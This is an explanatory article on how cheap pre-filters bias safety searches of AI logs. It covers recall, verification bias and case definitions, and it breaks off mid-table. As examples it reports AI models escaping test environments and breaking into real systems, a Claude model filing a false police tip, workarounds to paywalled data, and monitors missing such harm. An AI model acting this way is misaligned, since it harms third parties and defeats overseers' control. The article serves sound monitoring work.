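# Selection bias when cheap models pre-filter data for safety review

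## How a chain of filters works and why its losses stay hidden

Companies that run AI systems and researchers who study them often have to find a few harmful records in a very large collection. These may be chat logs in which an assistant encouraged a delusion, transcripts of software agents that exceeded their permissions, or web pages with instructions for a weapon. Having the best available judge read every record costs too much, so the search runs in stages. A cheap program scans all the records and discards most of them, then a stronger language model or a person judges the rest.

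This arrangement is a cascade, a sequence of filters in which the least expensive to run comes first and each stage receives only the records that the previous stage passed. The first-stage filter can be a keyword list, a search by similarity of meaning (an embedding search), a small classifier, a small language model, or a probe, which is a simple classifier that works on the internal activations of a larger model. The reviewer is the strong model or person that examines the records left after filtering. Nobody examines the discarded records, and some of them are harmful, so the search finds too few cases. If the filter discards some kinds of harm more readily than others, the cases found are also unrepresentative of those that exist, which is selection bias.

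### Why searches run in stages

One reason to filter is that severe cases are rare. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1,499,397 conversations, a random sample of one week's consumer traffic on Anthropic's Claude.ai, for exchanges that might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screened all of them and passed 110,233, or 7.35 percent, to a larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, which rated their severity. The most common severe pattern, in which the assistant confirms delusional beliefs or supplies fabricated information, occurred in 0.076 percent of conversations. At that rate, someone reading transcripts at random would have to read about 1,300 to find one such case. Some harms are far rarer. In *Needle in a Haystack*, Marchant and Rubinstein (2020) point out that when a class occurs once in a million records, an evaluator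 must expect to label a million records to find one example.

The other reason is money. According to Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, running Claude 3.5 Haiku as a safety filter alongside Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25 percent to the cost of inference. They write the average cost of a two-stage system as

cost per record = cost of stage one + f × cost of stage two,

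where f is the fraction of harmless records that get through stage one. (Harmful records are so few that their cost hardly matters.) A small f makes the expensive stage nearly free. In their tests, on prompts that sought help with biological weapons, the best cheap first stages cut the cost more than tenfold without a significant loss of performance.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the chain of filters to Viola and Jones, whose 2001 work on object detection used a first layer that needed little computation to reject most of an image and saved the heavier computation for the ambiguous parts. Safety systems for chat models now use the same design. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a probe that runs continuously while a model writes its answer and calls on a more computationally intensive classifier only when the probe's score warrants it. This combination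 used less computation and was more robust than a single classifier alone.

Those good results come from test sets in which every item already has a label, including the items that the first stage discards. Missed faces in face detection are also easy to check, because anyone can look at the photograph and see them. Real traffic, however, starts without labels, and the cascade determines which records ever get one.

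### Precision, recall and the empty cells

Measuring a filter requires a reference label, which is the judgement that evaluators treat as the truth, whether it comes from a person, a panel or a strong model. Sharma and colleagues checked Opus 4.5 against a human labeller, but they checked the Haiku screener against Opus 4.5, so a harmful conversation that Opus overlooks does not count as a miss by the screener.

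Given a reference label, prevalence is the share of all records that are harmful under the stated definition, precision is the share of flagged records that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful records that the search finds. In an invented example, a team has 10,000,000 conversations, of which 5,000 are harmful, so prevalence is 0.05 percent. The team's first-stage filter passes 200,000 conversations to the reviewer, and 4,000 of those are harmful.

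| Invented example | Truly harmful | Truly harmless | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passed by the filter | 4,000 | 196,000 | 200,000 |
| Discarded by the filter | 1,000 (no labels) | 9,799,000 (no labels) | 9,800,000 |
| Total | 5,000 (unknown to the team) | 9,995,000 (unknown to the team) | 10,000,000 |

The filter's precision is low, at 4,000 / 200,000, or 0.02, but the reviewer now sees a harmful conversation once in 50 records instead of once in 2,000. About 2 percent of the harmless conversations get through, so if the filter costs a hundredth as much per record as the reviewer, then by the cost formula the whole search costs roughly 3 percent as much as sending everything to the reviewer. The filter's recall is 4,000 / 5,000, or 0.80.

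The team never has the complete table. The reviewer's labels fill the top row, to the extent that they are correct. The team knows only the total for the bottom row, because it can count discarded records without judging them. It can therefore calculate precision, which depends only on the top row, but not recall or prevalence, which both depend on how many of the discarded records are harmful.

The top row doesn't limit the number that could go in the blank. In the invented example, the filter's recall would be 0.98 if it had discarded 100 harmful conversations and 0.17 if it had discarded 20,000. In both cases the reviewer would receive the same 200,000 conversations, confirm the same ones as harmful and report the same precision.

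People who work from the top row tend to overestimate how much they have found. In the classic demonstration, *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) tested an IBM search system on just under 40,000 documents that lawyers were using to defend a large corporate lawsuit. The lawyers wrote 51 requests, and paralegals turned these into keyword queries. Each search continued, with as many revisions as the lawyer wanted, until the lawyer stated in writing that the results were satisfactory, defined as containing more than 75 percent of the relevant documents. Blair and Maron then drew random samples from parts of the unretrieved collection where they expected to find relevant documents, and had the lawyers judge these without knowing where they came from. Over the 40 requests for which they calculated results, precision averaged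 79 percent and recall averaged 20 percent. The 20 percent is an upper limit because relevant documents outside the sampled parts were not counted.

High precision may have led the lawyers to assume high recall, but this is only a plausible guess. When Blair and Maron tested it, precision was somewhat higher (85 percent) on requests where the first results satisfied the lawyer, but the difference was not statistically significant. The lawyers saw only the retrieved documents, most of which were relevant. A language model is a much better filter than a keyword query from the 1980s, and its recall may well be much higher, but its users also see only the documents it selects.

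### How recall multiplies

The reviewer makes mistakes too. In the invented example it confirms 3,600 of the 4,000 harmful conversations that reach it. Stage recall is the share of harmful records that one stage keeps, counted among the harmful records that reached that stage. For the filter it is 0.80 and for the reviewer 3,600 / 4,000, or 0.90. Overall recall is their product:

(4,000 / 5,000) × (3,600 / 4,000) = 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72.

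The 4,000 cancels, which proves the rule, and the rule extends to any number of stages. Ten stages that each keep 99 percent of the harmful records reaching them together keep only about 90 percent. No later stage can bring back a record that an earlier one discarded, so a chain's recall can never exceed that of its weakest stage.

If the reviewer's threshold is fixed, adding a filter in front of it can only lower recall or leave it unchanged. In some settings, Cunningham and colleagues got slightly better scores from two stages than from the strong classifier alone, but their score measures how many harmful prompts a system catches at a given, low rate of false alarms, which lets the threshold vary. They think the cheap stage removed many harmless prompts that the strong classifier would have flagged, and few of the harmful ones. Removing those false alarms would let the second stage use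 a more lenient threshold and flag more prompts at the same false-alarm rate.

The product rule generally gives a wrong answer when applied to published recall figures for the filter and the reviewer, because recall depends on the cases as well as on the filter. Of the 5,000 harmful conversations in the invented example, say 4,000 are overt, with explicit requests and plain vocabulary, and 1,000 are subtle. The filter keeps 95 percent of the overt ones and 20 percent of the subtle ones, so its recall on this collection is 0.80, as before. The same filter would score 0.95 on a benchmark with only overt cases and 0.575 on one split evenly between the two kinds. Multiplying 0.95 by the reviewer's 0.90 would give an overall recall of about 0.86, but the actual figure is 0.72.

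Test sets lean towards easy cases because people who collect known positives and known negatives separately tend to pick clear ones. Medical researchers call the result spectrum bias. *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, a set of teaching notes, warns that studies which recruit the sick and the healthy separately often include people whose condition is more clear-cut than in ordinary practice.

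The rule requires the reviewer's recall on the harmful records that the filter passed, but a published figure usually describes an unfiltered sample. Even if each stage's recall were measured separately on the same 5,000 cases, at 0.80 and 0.90, overall recall could be anywhere from 0.70 to 0.80, depending on how many of the same cases both stages miss.

For the Claude.ai search, for example, Sharma and colleagues tested the screener by running both models on 5,000 conversations on which users had left feedback. The screener dropped 12.07 percent of the conversations in which Opus 4.5 rated either the potential for harm or an aggravating condition, such as a user in crisis, as moderate or severe, so its stage recall was about 0.88. They tested Opus 4.5 against 350 human ratings of 50 English-language conversations, chosen to overrepresent severe cases. Opus came within one severity level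 of the human in 96.29 percent of ratings.

The product of 0.88 and 0.96, about 0.85, is not a meaningful overall recall, because the second number measures agreement on a four-point scale, harmless cases included, and the two samples have little in common. The 0.88 also cannot safely be applied to the main search. The screener passed 21.6 percent of the feedback conversations but only 7.35 percent of the random traffic, so people evidently leave feedback on an unusual mix of conversations. Harmful conversations in that mix may be easier or harder to recognise than those in ordinary traffic, and the published figures do not show which.

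### Fewer cases, and different cases

A filter can do two kinds of damage. The first is lost yield, which means that fewer harmful conversations reach the reviewer. In the invented example, the filter fails to pass 1,000 of 5,000 harmful conversations. If it lost a fifth of the overt cases and a fifth of the subtle ones, the reviewer would get 3,200 overt cases and 800 subtle ones, the same proportions as before filtering. The team could still study what the harm looks like, estimate how much of it is subtle and train a classifier on the results, but with a smaller sample than it wanted. For many purposes that loss is acceptable.

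The filter in the example does something else.

| Invented example | Overt | Subtle | Subtle share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All harmful conversations | 4,000 | 1,000 | 20% |
| Passed by the filter | 3,800 | 200 | 5% |
| Discarded by the filter | 200 | 800 | 80% |

Subtle cases make up a fifth of all harmful conversations but only a twentieth of the harmful conversations that reach the reviewer. A team that studied only the passed cases would conclude that subtle harm is minor, and its reasoning would be sound given the records it had. Most of the evidence against that conclusion is in the discarded records, where four in five harmful conversations are subtle.

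Running the same filter over ten times as many conversations does not help, because it produces ten times as many cases in the same wrong proportions. Correcting the total does not help either. If the team learned that the filter's recall was 0.80 and scaled up its 4,000 cases accordingly, it would get the right total of 5,000 but estimate only 250 subtle cases, a quarter of the true number. To correct the proportions, it would need the filter's recall for each kind of case.

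A filter can also have high overall recall and still lose most of the subtle cases. If subtle cases were 1 percent of the harmful cases instead of 20 percent, the same filter would have a recall of 0.94 but would still lose four-fifths of the subtle ones. If those happen to be the dangerous ones, overall recall is almost useless for judging the risk.

The Claude.ai search has a mild form of this distortion, which Sharma and colleagues report. Their screener excluded a larger share of mild cases than of moderate and severe ones. This suits a study focused mainly on severe harm, and a designer might choose it on purpose. But the remaining cases are more severe, on average, than the full set, so using them to estimate what fraction of problem conversations are severe would give too high a figure.

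### Verification bias

Medical testing can leave the same cells empty. Begg and Greenes described the problem in 1983 and called it verification bias, the error that arises when only the cases flagged by a first test receive the definitive test. The usual example is the blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein that prostate tumours over-produce. The definitive test for prostate cancer is a biopsy. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* explains that doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose PSA is above some threshold, such as 4 nanograms per millilitre. Hospitals therefore learn a lot about how many men with high readings have cancer, but very little about how many men with low readings do.

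The PSA test corresponds here to the first-stage filter, and the biopsy to the reviewer. PBS (2003) reported on a study of 6,691 volunteers by Rinaa Punglia of Harvard Medical School and her team, who concluded that the test missed 82 percent of tumours in men under 60 and 65 percent in older men. The team said doctors had overrated the test because they did not routinely check readings that seemed healthy.

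*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* notes that checking only the positives makes a test's sensitivity, the medical name for recall, look too high, because the missed cases are never counted. In a cascade, the reviewer sees only records that the filter passed, so a team that calculates the filter's recall from reviewed records alone will get 100 percent, however bad the filter is.

Precision, the share of positives that are real, can still be estimated without bias if the decision to verify depends only on the first test's result, as de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011) explain in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*. A cascade meets this condition if the reviewer labels everything the filter passed, or a random sample of it. A team that labels only the short conversations, or the ones somebody found interesting, can also get its precision wrong.

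Researchers often failed to notice the problem in their own work. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review by Greenes and Begg of 145 investigations from 1976 to 1980, which found unrecognised verification bias in 26 percent. A later review of 112 studies in major medical journals found the bias in 54 percent.

Begg and Greenes also offered a correction. It takes the proportion of diseased people among the verified positives and applies it to all the positives, then does the same with the negatives. In the terms of a cascade,

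filter recall = (N₁ × p₁) / (N₁ × p₁ + N₂ × p₂),

where N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of passed and discarded records, and p₁ and p₂ are the harmful shares among those with a reference label in each group. The share p₂ estimates the elusion rate, the fraction of discarded records that are in fact harmful. The method assumes that within each group the choice of whom to verify is effectively random, and it needs at least some verified negatives.

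Medical studies often include a few patients who were fully checked despite a negative screening result, sometimes by accident. De Groot and colleagues re-analysed a study of a simple bedside test for elbow fractures, in which patients who tested negative were supposed to get a follow-up telephone call instead of an X-ray. In breach of the protocol, 181 of them had an X-ray. De Groot and colleagues used those results to correct the estimate of the test's accuracy, and the proportion of negative results that were truly fracture-free fell below the 97 percent that clinicians wanted.

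When a cascade runs as designed, the reviewer labels none of the records the filter discards. In the invented example, this leaves 9,800,000 conversations unlabelled, and p₂ is zero divided by zero. The only way to estimate p₂ is to deliberately label a random sample of the discarded records, and with harm this rare, a modest sample may well contain no harmful records.

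## Deciding what counts as a case and which records to search

In the invented example, the team starts with 10,000,000 conversations and a fixed definition of what makes one harmful. Both reflect choices made before the filter ran, and those choices can lose cases too. Suppose the company keeps another 2,000,000 conversations from a different product in a separate log, which the team forgot about, and 1,500 of those are harmful. The company then holds 6,500 harmful conversations. The search still confirms 3,600, so its recall over everything the company holds is 3,600 / 6,500, or about 0.55, instead of 0.72.

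The list of records acts as an extra stage in front of the filter. Its stage recall is 5,000 / 6,500, or about 0.77, and 0.77 × 0.72 again gives about 0.55. The list is harder to check than a filter because the team can sample the 9,800,000 conversations its filter discarded, but not a log it forgot to list.

### What counts as harm

Anthropic's 2026 investigations of its own models show how much a count can depend on the definition of a case. In July, the company searched its cybersecurity tests for cases where a Claude model had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to real systems. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three. Anthropic judged them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, partly because it had told the models they had no internet access. In September, after studying the transcripts more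 closely, it concluded that the same runs showed biased reasoning and recklessness, and classed both as misalignment.

A reviewer looking for misaligned behaviour could easily have passed over these runs in July and flagged them in September, but one looking for unauthorised access to real systems would have flagged them both times. Defining a case by an event is safer than defining it by a motive, because people can agree on what a model did while still disagreeing about why.

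The definition of a case also needs a severity threshold. The September assessment reported no further cases "of similar or worse severity". A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four milder kinds of behaviour, including submitting sensitive forms on real websites and working around restrictions to reach data behind a token or a fee. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about a murder through a Philadelphia police website on 18 July, and the police did not know about it until Anthropic told them in October. The tip ended up marked as spam, so it is reasonable to rank it below a break-in. But shortening the September result to "no further cases" would be misleading, because it leaves out the severity threshold.

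As a precaution, the reviewer can grade severity on a scale and the team can set the cutoff afterwards, so that they can lower it without reading everything again. This helps only with records that reached the reviewer. A first-stage filter tuned to severe cases will already have removed many milder ones, as the screener used by Sharma and colleagues did to some extent.

A definition can also require evidence that the records do not contain. Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the transcript of an internal research model that had broken into a real system. The monitor would have caught the incident, but probably only because the transcript included the model's own remark about the harm. The monitor did not flag the model's actions or their results, perhaps because, as Anthropic suggests, it is hard to tell from the transcript alone that any harm occurred. A search for actual damage would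 tend to miss such cases when the model made no such remark.

### What receives one label

The unit is whatever receives a single label, such as a message, a conversation, an account or one run of a software agent. If the unit is too small, the harm may not be visible in any single one. A conversation can become harmful gradually without containing any message that a reviewer would flag on its own. Someone planning an attack can ask about one innocent-looking step in each of ten conversations, and a reviewer who sees only one conversation at a time will label all ten harmless.

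Judging whole accounts would bring the ten sessions together, unless the person used several accounts. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) notes that people who run these attacks, which covertly extract one model's capabilities to replicate them in another, often work through networks of fraudulent accounts. A reviewer can see the whole campaign only if those accounts are grouped, and chat logs may lack the payment or network details needed to link them.

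When units are large, a reviewer can overlook one bad action in a very long record. The runs behind Anthropic's incidents each took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. A team can instead judge small pieces and flag the whole record if any piece looks harmful. Anthropic's cyber classifiers, which screen ordinary use of its released models, work this way and end a session after a single flagged turn. But longer records are more likely to be flagged by mistake. If a classifier wrongly flags one harmless turn in 1,000, and its mistakes are independent, a harmless run of 1,000 turns has a 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63 percent, chance of being flagged. This approach also misses harm that only shows when the pieces are read together.

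The count also depends on the unit. By September Anthropic had four incidents but seven runs, because four runs of one evaluation had attacked the same target. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a separate case, in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. That is one incident, or 21 percent of runs. In the invented example, if the 10,000,000 conversations came from 2,000,000 accounts and the 5,000 harmful ones from 2,500 of those accounts, prevalence would be 0.05 percent by conversation and 0.125 percent by account. A team that stores the account, run and target with every label can recount later in whichever unit it needs.

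### How Anthropic's first search missed an incident

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. In response, Anthropic began a review two days later and identified its three incidents within a day. The review covered 141,006 cybersecurity evaluation runs "where Claude could have obtained internet access", as Anthropic put it.

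Somebody had to work out which runs that phrase fitted. Until that week, neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside firm that built the evaluations involved, knew that the test machines were connected to the internet. The list of records therefore depended on which machines had been connected, the fact that was in doubt.

The scan was incomplete. Anthropic explained in September that it had used an agentic search, in which an AI agent decides where to look, because there were so many transcripts and the company wanted to disclose quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Staff found this set in August while assembling material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems and had agreed to investigate the incidents. When they scanned the set, they found a fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

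Adding the missed set brought the total to four incidents and moved the earliest from April, the date given in the July report, to January. Mythos 5 and the internal research model had reasoned that they were in a simulation, and the July report relied on such beliefs to explain what happened. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that Opus 4.6, the model in the January incident, never reasoned this way. In 87 percent of its reasoning it treated the systems it attacked as part of the authorised exercise. Four cases are too few to establish a pattern, but the omission affected what the company could say about when the problem began and what it looked like.

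All four incidents came from evaluations built by the same partner, an area Anthropic had been monitoring least. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), its earlier monitoring had missed evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all". The company monitored some high-risk evaluations, a few in real time, but it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. This may not be a coincidence, because a mistake in the set-up can persist for months when nobody reads the logs. A list of cases drawn from the records people already monitor will leave out the places where that has happened.

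Such gaps can be very large. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company left the filters off for eleven months on one stream of contractor chats. A team that built its record list from the filters' alerts would have had no records from that stream, whatever the chats contained.

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts. These included all transcripts from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous capabilities, as well as many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, environments for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and logs of subagents (helper agents started by another agent). A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts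 (1.9 percent) that it flagged. This second search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. How strongly this result suggests that there were no others depends on how many the first scan would have missed among the remaining 472 million transcripts.

### What finding the same four incidents tests

This kind of check is a positive control, which runs known cases through a process to see whether it finds them. For the four incidents to reappear, their transcripts had to be on the new list, the first scan had to match them, and Claude had to recognise them. The check could have exposed a missing folder, a broken pattern or a badly worded instruction to the reviewer. It also confirmed that the new list included at least part of the batch that the July search had missed.

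It is much weaker evidence about recall. Anthropic already knew what these incidents looked like when it designed the second search. All four arose from evaluations by one partner in which the internet had been left open by mistake, and the long runs probably contained many outside addresses. The first scan would have had only one chance to match an incident that involved a single web request. Counting by incident also made success easier, since the search needed to find only one of the Opus 4.7 incident's four runs.

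Even if the four had been a random sample of all such incidents, finding all of them would rule out only a recall below about 0.47 at the 95 percent level. A search with a recall of 0.47 finds four out of four about one time in 20, and a search with a recall of 0.5 does so with probability 0.5⁴, or about one time in 16.

No known incident can test whether the list covers records of a different kind. The 43 AISI runs would have been a useful check, because an outside body found them without Anthropic's search, but the September assessment left that incident for a separate study. Anyone relying on the wider search would want to know whether those runs were on the list and, if so, what each stage did with them.

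The search has kept growing since then. According to Park's *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a Korean summary of the October report, Anthropic began with cybersecurity tests that should have been offline, moved on to tests with deliberate internet access, and then looked for less severe cases. By October it was also searching lower-risk transcripts, internal use and training environments with internet access. Some of those transcripts were probably among the 481 million already searched, so a looser definition meant searching them again.

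METR's investigation could test the list more independently, because Anthropic agreed to give METR transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. METR does not appear to have published its findings as of early December 2026. In October it published a different review, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which relied solely on Anthropic's August Risk Report and so does not check the search.

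### Public chat collections that others have already filtered

Researchers without access to a company's logs often use public collections of chats, but others may already have filtered them for reasons unrelated to safety. *OnePred* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used two public collections, WildChat and ShareChat, to build a benchmark for predicting what a user will ask next, and reported how many conversations remained after each step.

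| Step in building the benchmark | WildChat | Kept from previous step | ShareChat | Kept from previous step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw collection | 3,199,000 | – | 130,000 | – |
| Simple rules | 148,000 | 4.6% | 30,500 | 23.6% |
| Screening by a language model (GLM-5) | 29,200 | 19.7% | 6,100 | 20.0% |
| Review by a stronger model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 21,000 | 72.0% | 4,700 | 77.2% |
| Shortened conversations added back | +6,700 | – | +1,200 | – |
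| Final benchmark, after removing near-duplicates and overlong samples | 18,300 | – | 1,900 | – |

The simple rules removed 95.4 percent of WildChat, mostly because Chen and colleagues kept only English. They also removed jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk the model out of its safety training, and the next step screened for safety, among other things. These filters are sensible for a benchmark of predictable questions. But anyone who later searched the benchmark for harmful conversations would far underestimate their prevalence and would learn nothing about other languages.

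The shortened conversations are harder to spot. When the screening model rejected a conversation of four or more turns, Chen and colleagues cut everything after the last turn that was still predictable. The result can look complete, but it omits any harm that developed towards the end.

Some filtering may have happened even earlier. Chen and colleagues link to a release called WildChat-4.8M, but their table starts from 3.2 million conversations. If the name refers to the number of conversations collected, about a third were missing before the first step. A safety team should check the release's documentation for the reason, and in particular for whether the publisher withheld conversations that a moderation tool had flagged.

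That would lower the number of harmful cases and also leave only those the moderation tool had failed to recognise, so the public file would resemble the records a cascade discards. In the invented example, most of the missed cases are subtle. A researcher who studied only such a file would therefore conclude that most harm is subtle, which is the opposite of the mistake made by a team that sees only what its filter passed.

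### Writing down the list and testing it

A team can do most of this before it chooses a filter.

1. Define the harm as an event, with a few examples just above and just below the severity bar, and state the unit that gets one label.
2. List every place where such records could exist before deciding which to search. Include partners' evaluations, contractors' work, training runs and subagent logs. Compare the total with a count from elsewhere, such as billing or computing records, to expose logs that nobody thought of.
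3. For each source, note the dates, the number of records and anything that has already removed or shortened some of them, such as deletion rules, moderation or a language filter. Give the size of each source left out and the reason.
4. Check any belief that decides what goes on the list. If the team excludes runs because they had no internet access, someone should confirm this from network logs instead of from the instructions given to the model.
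5. Collect incidents that came to light without the search, and keep them from whoever designs the filter. Outside testers such as AISI are one source, and people who run affected websites are another. The operator of a link-shortening service, for instance, reported one of the behaviours in Anthropic's October report. These incidents will lean towards conspicuous harm, because victims often notice nothing. When Anthropic contacted the organisations in its first three incidents, neither of the two it had reached by the end of July had detected the intrusion.
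6. Trace each known incident through the list, the filter and the reviewer, and record where it first drops out. If it was never on the list, find out what other records are missing for the same reason and add the whole batch.

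## Choosing the first filter and its threshold

Almost every first-stage filter scores each record and passes those that reach a threshold. The team has to choose a scoring method, which determines most of the filter's cost, and a threshold, which determines how much harmful data the filter discards.

### How each type of filter scores a record

The option that needs the least compute is a keyword list. A program counts how many of the listed terms appear in each record and selects the records that reach a threshold count. This is plain string matching, so it takes very little compute even on hundreds of millions of records. But the score depends only on vocabulary, so a record that describes the harm in other words scores zero.

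An embedding search compares meanings instead. An embedding model turns each record into a list of numbers, so that texts about similar things get similar numbers. The team embeds a description of the harm, or some known examples, and ranks the records by how closely their numbers match. The threshold is often a rank, such as the nearest 300 records. Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, spent $242 on embedding about 4.5 million chatbot conversations and the descriptions they wanted to match, after which each new query costs almost nothing.

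A small classifier learns from labelled examples. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) used logistic regression, which multiplies the numbers in a document's embedding by learned weights, adds them up and converts the total into a probability. *DETER* split each document into chunks and averaged their embeddings, so a single relevant paragraph in a long document has little effect on the score. Scoring each chunk separately and keeping the highest score avoids this, but produces more false alarms on long records.

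A prompted small language model needs no training. The team writes its definition of the harm into a prompt, and the model answers yes or no for each record. If the probability of that answer is available, it can serve as the score. This filter costs much more than the other types because it has to process the full text of every record, but it still costs far less than the reviewer. For its cost comparison, *CascadeFilter* (He, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) priced a small open model at $0.20 per million tokens and GPT-5.5 at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens.

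People often shorten the text to save money. When Wan and colleagues sorted conversations by the kind of work involved, they removed the chatbot's replies, partly because the replies distracted the small models from what the user had asked. A safety team that copied this step would delete evidence of anything the chatbot did wrong. Small models also reject relevant records. Wan and colleagues checked 50 cases where their models had decided that a conversation did not fit a work category, and they agreed with the models 73.4 percent of the time.

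A probe takes a weighted sum of activations that the chat model has already computed, so the text doesn't have to be processed twice. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this adds about 0.1 percent to the computation needed to run the chat model, although the figure is only illustrative because the model's true size is confidential. If a company stored only the text of old conversations, it would have to run the model over them again to get the activations. A team that can reach the model only through an ordinary chat interface cannot use a probe at all.

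How a probe combines its scores across a long text matters a great deal. A probe that averages over all the tokens (the word fragments a model processes) did worse in Cunningham and colleagues' tests than the smallest separate classifier they tried. Their better version scores each token and keeps a running average,

average now = 0.5 × score of this token + 0.5 × previous average,

and the record's score is the highest value that this average reaches. Three alarming tokens in a row, each scoring 1 after a long stretch of zeros, bring it to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875, however long the text is. In a text of 100,000 tokens, the plain average would be 0.00003.

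### A keyword list followed by a classifier

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents related to biological threats from training data so that the language models they trained would know little about the subject. Their filtering worked like a safety search, although they deleted what they found instead of studying it. Documents that the first stage did not flag stayed in the training data unexamined, so they correspond to the records that a pre-filter discards in a safety review.

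Llama 3.3 70B, a language model, generated the keyword list from 15,231 scientific papers that biosecurity researchers had collected as examples of the unwanted knowledge. It extracted technical terms that rarely appear in general text, then checked in a second prompt whether each term was relevant to biological risk on its own. O'Brien and colleagues then dropped terms that were too common in general biology papers, which left 6,178. Most are specialised, but the list also includes "bioinformatics" and the name of a commercial DNA extraction kit.

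A document with two or more of these terms went on to the second stage. In the main training corpus of about 410 million web documents, 8.42 percent did. The other 375 million or so never reached the classifier.

The classifier was a fine-tuned version of ModernBERT-Large, a small model that reads text but does not generate it. It scored long documents in chunks and flagged a document if any chunk scored above 0.0105. This low threshold reflects a decision to accept false alarms in order to miss fewer documents that should be flagged. The 0.0105 threshold removed about 5 percent of documents from the smaller, more scientific corpus used in the final phase of training, while a threshold of 0.5 removed 2 percent.

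Building the filter and running both stages on all the data added 0.83 percent to the computation needed to train the model. About half of that went on generating examples to train the classifier, and about a quarter went on running the classifier on the main corpus. Scaling up from that quarter suggests that running the classifier on every document, with no keyword list, would have taken roughly 2.6 percent of the training computation, or less if the flagged documents were longer than average. The keyword stage therefore avoided most of the classifier's computation, but this saving was small relative to training. Whether it was worthwhile depends on how many relevant documents the keyword list discarded.

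O'Brien and colleagues describe the list's recall as near-perfect. The list caught 98.02 percent of the relevant documents in a test set of papers from the same collection that supplied its terms, plus versions of those papers rewritten as lectures, exams and articles. Adding web documents that Llama had labelled as relevant raised this to 98.21 percent. But Llama had labelled only web documents that the list had already flagged, so the list could not have missed any of them. The first test set had 9,782 relevant documents, of which the list caught about 9,588. Adding 1,027 web documents and counting them all as caught gives 10,615 out of 10,809, which matches the reported 98.21 percent.

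The 98 percent therefore measures how well the list recognises scientific papers and text derived from them. It does not cover forum posts, news stories or other web text with fewer than two listed terms, because the test set could not include such documents. The finished models' average score on two tests of hazardous biology knowledge fell from about 40 percent without filtering to about 30 percent with it. This is some indirect reassurance, since the filters clearly removed much of the relevant text. A safety team has no equivalent test, because its aim is to find the cases themselves.

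### How far down the ranking to look

Wan and colleagues tested the threshold of their embedding search. They wanted at least 50 real conversations for each of 2,087 work activities in a US government classification. They first picked the 200 most promising activities using a quick search of the 10 conversations nearest to each task. For these activities, they then took the 300 nearest conversations per task and had small language models judge them.

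They then repeated the search for some of the activities, taking the nearest 1,000 and 10,000 conversations. They estimated that 9 percent of the activities that had fallen short of 50 at a depth of 300 would have reached it at 1,000, and 31.9 percent at 10,000. A team that stopped checking at 1,000 might have decided that 300 was nearly deep enough, even though there were more relevant conversations much further down the ranking.

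The search had an estimated overall recall of 0.18, because it covered 143 of the estimated 806 activities that a sufficiently broad and deep search would have covered. This is recall of activities, not of conversations, and it is rough because about 580 of the 663 missing activities come from applying the 31.9 percent rate to activities that were never searched properly. The loss was a deliberate tradeoff, since searching to a depth of 10,000 for every activity would have cost about 300 times as much. Precision was 0.91 in a hand check of 50 results, so this is another case of high precision with low recall.

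A safety team can run the same check on a few of its queries before choosing a cutoff. The check should go at least 30 times deeper than the planned cutoff and count the harmful cases in each band of ranks. If harmful cases still appear in the deepest band, the cutoff is too strict. Their absence there is weaker evidence that the cutoff is deep enough, because the 10,000 conversations nearest to a query are only the top 0.1 percent of a collection of 10,000,000.

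### Setting the filter for recall

The right balance between recall and precision depends on the consequences of a mistake. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) removed text about AI from a training corpus to test whether training on such text makes language models behave worse. Their keyword lists covered general discussion of AI as well as unfavourable mentions of intelligent non-human characters, such as the computer HAL 9000. They flagged 9.30 percent of the main corpus and 7.88 percent of the data for the later phase of training, and replaced the flagged documents with repeats of others. They could use a broad filter because wrongly flagging a harmless document had very little effect on their work, whereas in a safety search the reviewer has to read every document flagged by mistake.

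Glarou and Jaggi used the same classifier at two thresholds. To remove medical text, which was a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, they set the threshold to favor recall, because the model would still learn medicine from any document the classifier missed. To choose examples of medical text to train the model against, they set it to favor precision, because false positives would damage the model's general knowledge.

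| Purpose of the threshold | Share of corpus text above it | Recall | Precision |
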